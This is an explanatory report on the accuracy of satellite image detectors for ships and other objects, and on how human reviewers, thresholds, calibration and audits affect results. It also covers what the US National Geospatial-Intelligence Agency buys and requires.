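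The number of false detections depends largely on how much sea the software searches. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, a study that combines radar images with Global Fishing Watch's AIS data, gives an upper limit of 5.4 false detections per 10,000 square kilometres for its own detector. The researchers looked at remote waters with very little traffic, off countries where AIS works well, and counted every detection without a matching AIS broadcast as possibly false, though some must have been real ships.

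At that limit, a search of 100,000 square kilometres would produce up to 54 false detections. If the area contained 20 ships and the software found 16, precision could be as low as 0.23.

### Lower thresholds make more work

Reviewers can raise recall indirectly, because a customer who has them can set a lower threshold. The software then reports more weak candidates, including some real ships it would otherwise have discarded, and the reviewers remove the extra false ones.

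In 2019, Planet advised customers to discard low-scoring detections if false positives would cause them trouble, and said the best threshold "highly depends on the use case". Customers can raise the threshold, but they can't lower it below the lowest score in the delivered file. That floor was 0.25 in 2019 and 0.3 in Planet's later help page. With either floor, a customer could not recover a ship that scored 0.2 by checking the delivered detections. The current specification describes a scale from 0 to 1 without naming a new floor.

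Minimum confidence scores aren't comparable between firms, because two models can give the same object very different scores. Capella Space sets a minimum of 0.5 for ship detections in its main file, but this doesn't mean it is stricter than Planet.

Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how accurate the reviewer is. If lowering it let Planet's software find 900 of the 1,000 ships but raised false detections from 104 to 600, the reviewer would have 1,500 detections to check. The illustrative reviewer would deliver a file with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.86, almost the same as the original file without any review. A more careful reviewer, who accepted 99 percent of true detections and 5 percent of false ones, would improve the file to a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.89, but would have to check all 1,500 detections carefully.

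The extra candidates are usually much worse than the average detection. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) reports on a service that looks for internal waves, which travel below the surface of the sea and leave patterns in radar images:

| Threshold | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26,472 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 6,193 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

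These figures imply that about 20,300 false detections and 930 real waves scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A person checking these would find one real wave in every 23 detections and, at ten seconds each, would need 59 hours. Raising the threshold saves that time without retraining the model, but it loses the 930 real waves. Only a better model could reduce false detections and missed waves at once.

Rough water can add to the false detections that people have to check. In *Where are the Whales* (2025), Robinson, Goetz and colleagues used software to flag unusual spots in sharp satellite images, then had experts check them for whales. In a calm scene off Argentina, the software flagged 81 of 84 known whales along with 276 other things. In a rougher scene, where the researchers loosened the threshold to avoid missing whales, it flagged 54 of 59, along with 3,622 false positives, most of them probably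 whitecaps.

Checking only the flagged spots saved a lot of time in calm water. Three experts each checked 220 spots in a new scene of 1,056 square kilometres, which took them 31 minutes in total. One person would have needed about 35 hours to search the whole scene, based on an earlier estimate of how fast people search such images. But at the same pace per spot, the three experts would have needed more than eight hours in total for the rough scene off Argentina, which is only about half as large. They also saw only squares of 100 by 100 metres around the flagged spots, so they could not have found whales elsewhere.

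A threshold that works today may not work next year. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* set different thresholds for five periods between 2016 and 2021 so that its radar detector would keep finding 60 percent of ships between 15 and 20 metres long as the images changed. For one satellite, the required brightness rose from 14 standard deviations above the surrounding sea to 22. If Planet's images change in a similar way, a constant floor of 0.3 could miss a different share of ships from one year to the next.

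The models described in *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023) favour precision because users asked for it. One model detects ships' lights at night and discards every detection under cloud, since moonlit clouds can look like vessels. Users accept that this loses real ships. By contrast, *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) uses two thresholds for a detector meant to run on a satellite. The detector reports ships at a threshold of 0.30 but uses a lower one to decide which parts of the image to keep. This is sensible because a weak candidate can be rejected later if the image still exists.

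### Sending only the doubtful detections to a person

A firm can save reviewers' time by automatically accepting detections with high confidence scores and sending reviewers only the doubtful ones. This works well if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 70 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.7 are correct. Neural networks often aren't calibrated, and their scores tend to be too high, according to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025).

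The scores in the Wisconsin trial were far too high. Only about 35 percent of the detections that scored above 0.8 turned out to be manure, as did less than 10 percent of those that scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The scores were still useful for ranking detections, but a customer who accepted everything above 0.8 without checking would have been wrong about two times in three. Planet's scores for new roads and buildings, by contrast, understate how many of the changes are real.

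A customer can correct the scores by checking a few hundred detections in each band and noting what share are real. If 35 percent of those above 0.8 are real, the customer treats each detection in that band as having a 35 percent chance of being real. This correction holds only while real objects stay about as common. For example, if scores are perfectly calibrated in a busy strait, a detection scored 0.7 there has a 70 percent chance of being a ship. In water where ships are ten times rarer but waves are just as common, the odds fall from 7:3 to 0.7:3, and the chance drops to 19 percent.

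*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a method with two thresholds. The software accepts every case that scores above the upper threshold, rejects every case below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. Moving the thresholds apart improves the expected F1 but gives people more work, so an organization can set them as far apart as its staff have time for. The calculation assumes calibrated scores, and with scores like those in Wisconsin it would send the wrong cases to the reviewers.

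Checking only the low-scoring detections can keep more real ships in the final file than checking everything. Suppose that 600 of Planet's 944 detections have high scores and only 12 of them are false. The illustrative reviewer checks just the other 344, of which 92 are false. The final file has a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.83, compared with 0.97 and 0.80 when the reviewer checks all 944. Recall is higher because the reviewer has fewer chances to reject a real ship.

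An experiment on wildfire smoke gives some support for this. *Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery via CBAM-Augmented EfficientNet* (2026) describes software that sorts satellite image patches by smoke density and estimates the uncertainty of each classification. It classified 91.1 percent of all patches correctly, and 96.7 percent of the half with the lowest uncertainty. If these are simple shares of the patches, about four-fifths of the mistakes were in the uncertain half, which would go to an analyst. But accuracy was only 95.1 percent in the fifth with the lowest uncertainty, so the software still misclassified about one in twenty of the patches that would seem safest to leave unchecked.

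Variation in the boxes a ship detector draws can also reveal uncertainty. *Ship Detection in SAR Images with Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) runs the same radar image through a model several times, with random parts of the model switched off. If a ship's box shifts between runs, or disappears in one of them, the detection is doubtful and a good candidate for a person to label. This may catch some errors that a single confidence score would miss.

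None of these methods will catch a mistake that the software makes confidently, such as giving a high score to a decoy that looks just like an aircraft. A firm that accepts high scores automatically should also have people check a random sample of them. The check will show how often the automatic decisions are wrong, but it won't correct errors outside the sample.

### Estimating what the software missed

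Missed ships are harder to count than false detections because the delivered file doesn't include them. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) explains that a detector's scores can't be calibrated against recall because an object the detector never reported has no score. To count missed ships, someone has to look where the software reported nothing or find another source that lists the ships.

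The simplest way to estimate how many tiles contain missed ships is to check a random sample of the image tiles without detections. Suppose a person searches 300 of these tiles and finds no ships. If 1 percent of the tiles contained a missed ship, the chance of drawing 300 empty tiles would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The customer can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the tiles contain a missed ship.

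A limit of 1 percent still allows many misses over a large area. If each tile covers one square kilometre, the software could have missed ships in up to 100 tiles of a 10,000-square-kilometre search. To lower the limit to one tile in 10,000, a person would have to check about 30,000 tiles, spot every ship in them, and find none that the software had missed. For rare objects, an audit of this kind can rule out very poor performance but can hardly show that the software is good.

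People can make better use of their time by checking more tiles where they expect to find ships. *DISCount* (Perez, Maji and Sheldon, 2023) describes a method for correcting counts that chooses tiles with a probability proportional to the detector's count. A person counts the real objects in each chosen tile and divides that number by the detector's. Multiplying the detector's total by the average of these ratios gives the corrected estimate. If the software reported 944 ships and the average ratio was 1.06, the estimate would be about 1,000. The method also gives a margin of error, so checking can stop once the estimate is precise enough.

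This method took between a twelfth and a ninth as much work as sampling tiles evenly on the tasks the researchers tried, which included counting damaged buildings after the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia. In an earlier project on birds in weather radar, people spent 184 hours vetting nearly 64,000 detections, about ten seconds each.

But the method has a weakness with missed objects. A tile where the software detects nothing would never be chosen, so the researchers add a small amount to its count to give it a chance. Such tiles are still rarely chosen, and one missed ship in one of them can change the estimate sharply. The method also improves only the total and doesn't show a patrol crew where the missed ships are.

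Ships' position broadcasts (AIS) offer a way to check detections without relying on anyone's eyesight. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* takes ships that broadcast their position within two minutes of a radar image and counts how many the software found. The software found more than 95 percent of those over 50 metres long and about 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 metres. The share fell steeply below 25 metres and was also lower where ships were less than a kilometre apart. Planet could publish the same breakdown for its own detector. In 2019 it left customers to match its detections to AIS data, offering to show them how but not to supply the data.

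In *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (2022), Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues estimated how many ships neither radar nor AIS had recorded. They compared 24 radar images of fishing grounds with AIS and found that the radar had missed about a quarter of the broadcasting vessels. It detected more than 90 percent of those 60 metres long but only about 20 percent of those 20 metres long. In the Indian Ocean images, 88 radar detections had no matching broadcast. The researchers used the detection rate for each length to work out how many similar vessels the radar had probably missed. For example, a 40-metre vessel has roughly a 55 percent chance of being detected, so each one detected represents about 1.8 vessels. They estimated a total of 172 non-broadcasting vessels, give or take 30, almost twice as many as the radar had detected.

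This assumes that ships without AIS are as easy to detect as broadcasting ships of the same length. But wood and fibreglass reflect radar less than steel does, and if the silent ships are more often made of them, the true number is higher than 172. The method also can't work where almost nobody broadcasts.

The last method uses two independent searches of the same image and needs no broadcasts. Suppose a person who hasn't seen the software's detections finds 80 ships, the software finds 84, and 70 are on both lists. The software found 70 of the person's 80 ships, or 87.5 percent. If it found the same share of all the ships, there must be 84 ÷ 0.875, or 96. The two lists together contain 94 different ships, so about 2 ships are on neither list.

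The searches have to be independent for this to work. A person who sees the software's boxes first will agree with it more often, and the estimate will be too low. The 84 detections must also be real. If 5 of them were waves, the estimate would drop from 96 to 90.

Even a separate search isn't fully independent, because people and software tend to miss the same ships. In this example, each finds 95 percent of the easy ships and 20 percent of the hard ones, such as small grey boats in rough water:

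| | Real ships | Found by the person | Found by the software | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 76 | 76 | 72 |
| Hard | 40 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 84 | 84 | 74 |

The formula gives 84 × 84 ÷ 74, or about 95 ships, when there are really 120. The software therefore seems to have found 88 percent of the ships, when it found 70 percent. Both searches look better than they are because the ships on both lists are mostly the easy ones to find.

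Wildlife researchers have used this kind of calculation for years and know its limits. *Drone images afford more detections of marine wildlife than real-time observers* reports that three reviewers each found between 80 and 98 percent of the dugongs visible in aerial photographs, and that together they found nearly all of them. But a dugong too deep to appear in the photograph is missing from all three lists, and a fourth reviewer wouldn't find it either. *Errors in aerial survey count data* describes the same problem with land animals hidden by vegetation. It also found that one observer often missed what another on the same side of the aircraft had recorded, in about 36 percent of observations in one set of surveys. Comparing the observers' lists reveals those misses, but not the animals hidden from both.

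A person searching a 50-centimetre SkySat image could see many boats that neither people nor software can make out in a 3-metre Dove image taken at almost the same time. Planet already pairs such images to label aircraft, so it could also pair them to measure how many boats its ship detector misses.

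## How reliable are the people who check?

Satellite firms don't publish how often their reviewers reject real objects or accept false ones, but experiments with overhead images suggest that these rates vary widely. Reviewers looking for missile sites made almost no mistakes. When reviewers checked labels of building damage in satellite images, a committee later changed about one in five of the labels they had approved.

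People can disagree even when counting parked cars. *Artificial Intelligence for Analysts in the Age of Rapid Revisit* (Estrada, Governski and Betz, 2020) describes a demonstration for Maxar in which nine people counted the cars in a marked part of Hyundai's factory lot in Ulsan, South Korea. The image had 30-centimetre pixels, and each count took 20 to 30 minutes. Five data scientists counted 880, 883, 953, 1,013 and 1,049 cars. Two of the paper's authors counted 1,117 and 1,129, and Estrada's mother and niece counted 1,041 and 1,182.

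The median human count was 1,041 cars, and the highest count was 34 percent above the lowest. People disagreed about shadows, partly visible cars, and whether one parking space held a car. Maxar's algorithm took less than half a second and counted 1,267, which is 22 percent above the median and higher than every human count.

Maxar presents this as evidence that software can give "an almost exactly right number". But nobody in the comparison had the true number, though Hyundai presumably knew it. The algorithm may have found tightly parked cars that all nine people missed, or it may have counted shadows. The data scientists counted 956 cars on average and the other four people counted 1,117, so training didn't establish the correct number either. For an earlier trial, Maxar picked a car plant in Alabama partly because white lines between the parking spaces made hand counting easier.

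These differences matter most to a customer who wants to track changes. If one of the nine counted on Monday and another on Tuesday, the count could rise by 300 cars even if no cars had arrived.

### How far annotators agree

Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024) used a much better standard of comparison in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*. They asked 24 students at Ben-Gurion University to mark small solar panels in aerial photographs of the Negev desert, with 15-centimetre pixels. For the reference labels, one expert marked the panels, a second person checked them, and four more experts who knew the area had to agree on every one.

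The students missed real panels more often than they marked false ones. Their precision was 0.05 to 0.10 higher than their recall, whether they worked alone or in groups. The researchers think people mark a panel only when they feel confident. Six of the students had an average of 22 months' experience on professional annotation projects, but they did not do significantly better than the rest. With only six of them, a modest advantage could easily have gone undetected.

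*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger dataset: 74,128 damage labels that 187 people, nearly all of them school students, gave to buildings after hurricanes and other disasters. Software had already outlined the buildings, so they only had to choose a level of damage. One reviewer then checked each label, and a committee went through the labels again and corrected them.

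| Images | Pixel size | Original labels that differed from the committee's | Reviewed labels that the committee changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 3 cm | Not known, originals not kept | 6.9% |
| Crewed aircraft | 15 cm | 25.3% | 14.1% |
| Satellite | 30 cm | 37.0% | 20.9% |

The single review removed about 44 percent of the disagreement in both the aircraft and the satellite images. When a reviewer changed a satellite label, the committee kept the new label 77 percent of the time. The reviewers' main weakness was letting doubtful labels stand, as the committee changed 20 percent of the satellite labels that reviewers had left alone.

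The committee's labels could be wrong, because its members judged the same images and nobody inspected the buildings. The members also saw the earlier labels, which may have influenced them. Choosing a level of damage is harder than saying whether a ship is there, so a reviewer of ship detections would probably disagree with a committee less often, at least about large ships.

Some published agreement rates are high because the people labeling the images did not have to decide whether the object existed. *RipBench* (2026) is a set of images of rip currents, narrow flows of water that run out from a beach. Two experts each relabeled 200 frames that the other had labeled, without seeing the original labels. They agreed on 95 to 98 percent of the currents at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5, but on only 52 to 68 percent at 0.75. Earlier checks had already established that each frame contained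 a current, so the experts disagreed only about its edges. Their agreement rate is therefore very weak evidence of how reliably someone can tell whether a white speck is a boat or a wave.

### A shortlist of missile sites

People can be excellent reviewers of machine detections when the object is distinctive. Marcum, Davis and colleagues tested this at the University of Missouri in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), using the search that Cannaday and colleagues later improved on. Three students searched the whole study area by eye. Six other people reviewed only the software's roughly 2,100 candidates, one at a time, and pressed a key to accept or reject each.

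| Person | Experience with such images | Method | Time | Sites found, of 16 | False sites accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500–900 hours | Whole area | 76.8 hours | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 500–900 hours | Whole area | 61.5 hours | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 500–900 hours | Whole area | 41.5 hours | 14 | 0 |
| 4 | None | Shortlist | 35 minutes | 15 | 1 |
| 5 | None | Shortlist | 50 minutes | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | None | Shortlist | 45 minutes | 11 | 1 |
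| 7 | None | Shortlist | 40 minutes | 14 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,000 hours or more | Shortlist | 27 minutes | 15 | 0 |
| 9 | 1,000 hours or more | Shortlist | 59 minutes | 15 | 0 |

The four novices had a combined F1 of 89.9 percent, nearly the same as the 90.0 percent for the three students who had spent weeks of working time on the search. The novices' 81-fold time saving counts only human work, and the software also needed about 13 hours to process the images, after nearly a day of training.

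The shortlist helped most in one zone that held four sites. The three students who searched by eye missed 5 of 12 chances to find a site there, while the six reviewers missed none of 24. A site can be obvious in a picture centred on it even if it is easy to overlook when searching thousands of square kilometres of countryside.

Fourteen of the 16 sites came from an open-source list. All three students found the other two, and the researchers added them to the reference labels. One of the 16 never reached the reviewers, although the detector had given it a confidence score of 99.999 percent. A later step in the software deleted it because no neighbouring square had triggered a detection. The table therefore counts it as a miss for all six reviewers, although none of them could have avoided it. A site that was not on the list and that neither the students nor the software found would not count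 as a miss for anyone.

Excluding the deleted site, the six reviewers made a total of 90 decisions about real sites. They accepted 85 (about 94 percent), and one novice made 4 of the 5 wrong rejections. They wrongly accepted 3 of more than 12,000 false candidates (about 0.02 percent).

These results are remarkable, but the test was so small that finding or missing one site changes a person's recall by six percentage points. Different people did the two kinds of search, which may explain some of the difference in results. Person 8 co-wrote the paper and prepared the training materials, so a perfect score is less surprising. The test also used missile sites, which are much easier to recognize than fishing boats.

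### Accepting a suggestion too readily

People may accept a machine's suggestion without looking hard enough, which psychologists call *automation bias*. The missile reviewers showed almost no sign of it, but they had good reason to distrust their list, which held about 140 false candidates for every real site.

*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) found some evidence of it in satellite images. People on Mechanical Turk searched for McDonald's restaurants in black-and-white satellite pictures of American towns. Some pictures had no marks. In others, software drew a red box around anything it rated at least 50 percent likely to be a restaurant. In a third version, called *soft highlighting*, the software tinted the picture red, more strongly where it rated a restaurant more likely.

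The boxes were not very trustworthy. Each picture had an average of six, and at most one restaurant. Both kinds of marking still helped:

| Test | No marks | Boxes | Red tint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found when people could keep guessing | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Restaurants found when people had one answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |

Ninety people took part in each of these tests. In another test, with 84 people and a restaurant in every picture, the tint cut the typical search time from 9.7 seconds to 5.4. In a direct comparison, the times were 5.2 seconds with the tint and 7.4 with boxes.

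Over-acceptance appeared in the pictures with no restaurant, where people were more likely to point to a wrong building when the picture had either kind of marking. But people with marks also found so many more real restaurants that, on a measure that counts both hits and false alarms, they did better than people alone and better than the software alone. The tint's advantage over boxes was less certain on this measure.

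People with boxes found about as many of the restaurants that the software hadn't marked as people without boxes did. Kneusel and Mozer had expected the boxes to draw attention away from those restaurants. Their volunteers were new to the task, and the researchers leave open how much boxes would help experts.

In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), people looked for armed individuals among unarmed ones. Help from a detector reduced their false alarms but made no significant difference to how often they missed a target because they never looked at it. So software can raise or lower false alarms, and one experiment is not enough to predict its effect on a ship analyst.

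Radiologists have studied the problem for longer, and their results are more worrying. Kneusel and Mozer describe an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which accurate marks helped radiologists, but less accurate ones made them miss more of the unmarked tumours. In another, by Alberdi and colleagues, a misplaced mark led to twice as many missed targets as no mark.

This also applies to an analyst who searches a full satellite image with the software's boxes on it. It hardly applies to one who sees only a cutout around each detection, because the cutout contains little else to overlook. That analyst can still accept a false detection, such as a wave marked as a ship.

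Professionals may be less likely than volunteers to trust automated output too readily. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that found no bias all used experts doing tasks from their own work, and the studies that found bias in similar conditions found only weak evidence of it. Five of the nine studies that found bias used Mechanical Turk workers, who had little reason to care about the answer. This evidence is more reassuring about naval analysts than about contractors paid per label.

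In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting emissions figures from company reports, and their attitudes towards AI predicted their success better than their demographic characteristics did. A satellite firm could measure how often its reviewers accept wrong detections by copying the design of *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In that study, people from the US Military Academy and the general public identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, before and after receiving advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong.

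### Missing things because they are rare

People find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* explains that they demand stronger evidence before they report a target and stop looking sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes a simpler reason, that people's attention drifts when they find nothing.

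Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues tested something close to this with their solar panels. Each student searched two areas with the same number of panels, one of 0.15 square kilometres and one of 4 square kilometres. Precision was 0.04 lower in the larger area, perhaps because it contained more water heaters and striped tarpaulins that look like panels. The reported differences imply that recall fell more, by about 0.07, but that fall wasn't statistically significant. The experiment had too few students to confirm the rare-target effect or rule it out.

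In the missile study, real sites made up 0.7 percent of the shortlist, and reviewers wrongly rejected 6 percent of the real sites they saw. That is a low miss rate for such a rare object. But the software had put its strongest candidates first in each zone, so many real sites may have appeared before the reviewers grew bored. Nobody reviewed a list in which sites were common, so the study can't show whether rarity affected the miss rate.

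Laboratory results are much worse. Untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when a tenth of the images or fewer contain one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. Trained radiologists and airport officers also miss more targets when targets are rare.

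Hospital cancer screeners and airport baggage checkers look for things that are rarely there, much like an analyst who searches empty ocean for one smuggler's boat. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports breast cancer in three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put prevalence well below 1 percent in both cancer screening and baggage checks. But a tumour can blend into the tissue around it, while most large ships stand out from calm water, so the size of the low-prevalence effect may be very different at sea.

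The comparison does not hold for someone who reviews a good detector's output. At Planet's published precision of 0.89, nearly nine in ten ship detections are real, so false detections are rare. If reviewers get used to the common answer, they will get used to saying yes and will accept waves as ships. With the missile list, they would get used to saying no and would reject real sites. This is an inference from laboratory work, not a measurement on ship detections. However, Marcum and colleagues did see the risk, and gave their reviewers a key for going back because rapid reviewing makes people repeat the same keystroke by mistake.

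### What makes checkers more reliable

Having several people look at the same image helps a little. In the solar-panel experiment, groups of three had a precision 0.035 higher than individuals. Groups whose members worked separately and then voted scored 0.03 higher than groups in which each person corrected the one before. Neither arrangement significantly improved recall.

That is disappointing, because a majority vote should recover many of the objects that individuals miss. If three people each found 80 percent of the panels and missed different ones at random, at least two would find about 90 percent. The actual checkers probably missed many of the same panels, such as those in shadow. A firm that cares most about missed objects could accept anything that one person marks, but it would also accept everyone's false detections.

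Working in pairs didn't solve the rare-target problem in the laboratory either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and telling people whether they were right. This also produced more false alarms, which for a coastguard would mean more wasted trips.

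The effect of feedback alone is harder to judge. In Kneusel and Mozer's tests, people found far more restaurants when a buzzer immediately signaled wrong answers than when there was no buzzer. But the buzzer also let them try again, so we can't tell from the two tests how much they learned from it. Feedback also requires knowing the right answer. AIS can often supply it for ships within minutes, but not for ships that aren't broadcasting.

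In a *blind review*, the checker gives an opinion before seeing the software's answer. Kneusel and Mozer report an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues showed radiologists the software's marks either together with the image or after a first reading. The marks made the radiologists perform worse when they appeared with the image but had little effect when they appeared afterwards. Blind review thus prevented the harm in that case but brought little benefit, and it takes longer because the person has to search the whole image. For satellite cutouts, a firm could use a quicker version in which it mixes real detections with random pieces of sea, so that reviewers could not assume the software had detected a ship in every cutout. Nobody in these experiments tried this.

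Sharper images seem more likely to help reviewers. The committee changed 21 percent of the damage labels it reviewed on satellite images, 14 percent on images from crewed aircraft and 7 percent on drone images. Manzini and colleagues warn that the three sets covered different disasters and had different annotators, so pixel size may not explain the whole difference. Still, it makes sense that coarser images would lead to more corrections. Maxar's demonstration also showed that parked cars become hard to tell apart when the pixels grow from 30 to 80 centimetres. Even a careful reviewer can do little to correct an error caused by a coarse image if that image is all they have.

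Some remedies change the working conditions instead. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. In *Attention allocation aid for visual search*, Deza, Peters and colleagues (2017) used eye tracking to manage how long people searched each simulated aerial image, which saved time without reducing or improving accuracy.

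Seeded test items are images with a known answer that a supervisor slips into the normal work. They are meant to keep people alert, but the evidence that they do is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines the idea because earlier remedies had mostly failed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding such items was no better at catching targets than having two people screen every case.

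Hidden test detections would be useful to a satellite firm even if they improved nobody's performance, because the firm could use them to measure it. Suppose a firm hides 100 confirmed ships among a reviewer's detections and the reviewer accepts 95. The reviewer's true acceptance rate for ships is then probably between 89 and 98 percent. The firm could also hide 100 waves wrongly detected as ships to estimate how often the same reviewer accepts false detections. The test ships would have to include small and blurred ones in the same proportion as the daily work, or the test would overstate the reviewer's accuracy.

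## What do government buyers ask for, and how much time does that leave for checking?

A satellite firm has more reason to employ careful reviewers if its customers insist on them. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) buys detections from BlackSky, Planet, Vantor and Ursa Space. It has announced what it buys and how much it may spend, but not how accurate the detections must be or whether a person must check them before delivery.

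### What the agency buys

NGA began in August 2021 with Economic Indicator Monitoring, a five-year contract that it divided among five companies, including BlackSky and Royce. Despite the contract's name, the companies also looked for aircraft, military developments and damaged buildings, according to NGA's *Beyond Pixels*. NGA held nine competitions for orders in the first 17 months, and in November 2022 it raised the contract's ceiling from $29 million to $60 million. Caitlin Kim, who managed the programme, described the work as "things we could do in-house".

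Two much larger contracts followed. NGA (2024) chose ten companies for Luno A, which has a ceiling of $290 million over five years and covers economic activity, the environment and military capabilities. NGA (2025) then chose thirteen for Luno B, which has a ceiling of $200 million and a similar scope. BlackSky, Ursa and Vantor won places on both, and Planet won one on Luno B.

Under Luno A, NGA buys results rather than software. In its notice to bidders, *LUNO A* (2023), the agency asked for products, data or services made from unclassified commercial sources on unclassified networks, and ruled out technology it would have to install on its classified networks. An army that installs Preligens' detector can rerun it on an old image if it suspects a mistake, but NGA would presumably have to ask the vendor to do so.

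Unclassified results are easier to share with other agencies and allies. Alberto Valverde, who worked on commercial analytics at NGA, said another reason to buy them is that the agency's own analysts can then work on other tasks.

The ceilings make the contracts look bigger than they are, because a ceiling is the most that NGA may spend and the companies compete for each order. BlackSky (2024) announced a Luno A award of "up to $290 million", a limit it shared with nine other companies. BlackSky's order for monitoring facilities is worth up to $24.4 million over four years, of which NGA initially awarded $2 million, according to Via Satellite's *NGA Awards BlackSky Potential $24M Luno A Task Order for AI-Based Analytics*.

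NGA (2025) published the values of the first six Luno orders in July 2025. The table's values for later awards come from Defense Daily's *NGA Awards Planet $22M Luno B Option For Maritime Domain Awareness*, Oxford's *NGA taps Vantor for AI change detection from space* (2026) and ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor to Provide NGA With Orbital Intelligence Under New Luno B Contract*.

| Company | What NGA ordered | Contract | Value |
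|---|---|---|---|
| Vantor | Aircraft, ships, vehicles and railcars at chosen sites | Luno A | $3.5 million |
| Electromagnetic Systems | "Feature ID" | Luno A | $3.6 million |
| Ursa Space | Oil production and storage | Luno A | $13.8 million |
| BlackSky | Objects and changes at chosen sites | Luno A | Up to $24.4 million |
| BlackSky | Changes caused by people, over wide areas | Luno A | Not announced |
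| NV5 Geospatial | Human geography | Luno B | $4.5 million |
| Ursa Space | Moving or changing objects, with alerts | Luno B | $21 million |
| Planet | Ship-to-ship transfers and "dark" ships | Luno B | $13 million, plus a $22 million option |
| Vantor | Changes in land use | Luno B | $5.3 million |
| Vantor | Objects in orbit | Luno B | $2.3 million |

These values total about $113 million, or 23 percent of the combined ceiling, and NGA may not spend all of it. Chowdhry (2026) reported in *BlackSky* that NGA had renewed BlackSky's facility order in March for a seven-figure sum. The firm's chief executive, Brian O'Toole, welcomed the renewal in what he called "a strained budget environment".

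Money was also short in July 2026, when NGA invited companies to propose software that would find changes affecting its base maps of the world. NGA warned in its notice, *Foundation GEOINT (FG) Change Detection (CD) Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (reproduced by HigherGov), that it had no funds for the project yet. Washington Technology's *NGA wants ideas for automatically spotting changes in its geospatial data* (2026) inferred that the agency wanted a pool of suppliers to call on once it had money.

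### What is public about required accuracy

NGA posted the draft terms for Luno A on an acquisition website that requires an account, and gave companies a week to comment. If those terms set a minimum precision or recall, the public can't readily see it. BlackSky (2025) claimed to meet NGA's "stringent requirements" when it won the change-detection order, but didn't specify any of them. The firm's advertisement for a quality control analyst mentions service-level agreements but gives no figures.

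The public requirements are about time. Vantor says its Luno A order requires several images of a site within specified periods, and the software's output within hours of each image. Speed is easier to enforce than accuracy because NGA can see immediately that a file is late, but won't know that it omits an aircraft unless someone looks for it.

Vantor's order probably sets some standard for accuracy too, since the company brought in another firm, Enabled Intelligence, to help with "model validation and verification". But that phrase describes testing the model, and doesn't show that anyone at Enabled Intelligence looks at individual detections before NGA receives them.

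NGA can also test a product before buying it. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, described no-cost trial agreements that let the agency "test drive" a commercial service. He said NGA had made 53 of these agreements since 2018 and that more than a dozen had led to a contract or a joint research agreement. NGA therefore probably has its own accuracy figures for some commercial detectors, but Whitworth gave none.

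NGA's July 2026 invitation asks for each reported change to come with its location, date, source, area and a confidence score, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Seeks AI-Powered Tech for Global GEOINT Change Detection*. The score helps analysts sort the changes, but the article doesn't mention any requirement that vendors calibrate it. Without such a requirement, a vendor could meet the request with scores as misleading as those in the Wisconsin manure trial.

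The project could also produce many more false detections. Analysts currently have to choose an area before the software compares images of it, and they presumably choose places where they expect changes. NGA wants software that searches the whole world without this step. Real changes are rarer in most other places, so the same detector would have lower precision.

### What accreditation covers

Since 2024 NGA has been building a scheme, the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, to approve image-recognition models. In DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), Whitworth said the scheme was needed for *positive identification*, which means establishing what an object is before acting against it. He said a mistake might lead to "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation".

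NGA (2024) defined accreditation as an evaluation of how soundly a developer builds and tests a model. This is useful because it could reveal that a firm tested its model on images of the same ports it trained on. But a soundly built and tested model can still miss a third of the small boats, so users can't infer the error rate from accreditation alone. The agency has also set criteria for a *model card*, a standard summary of a model's purpose and performance. Whitworth didn't list the criteria in his speech.

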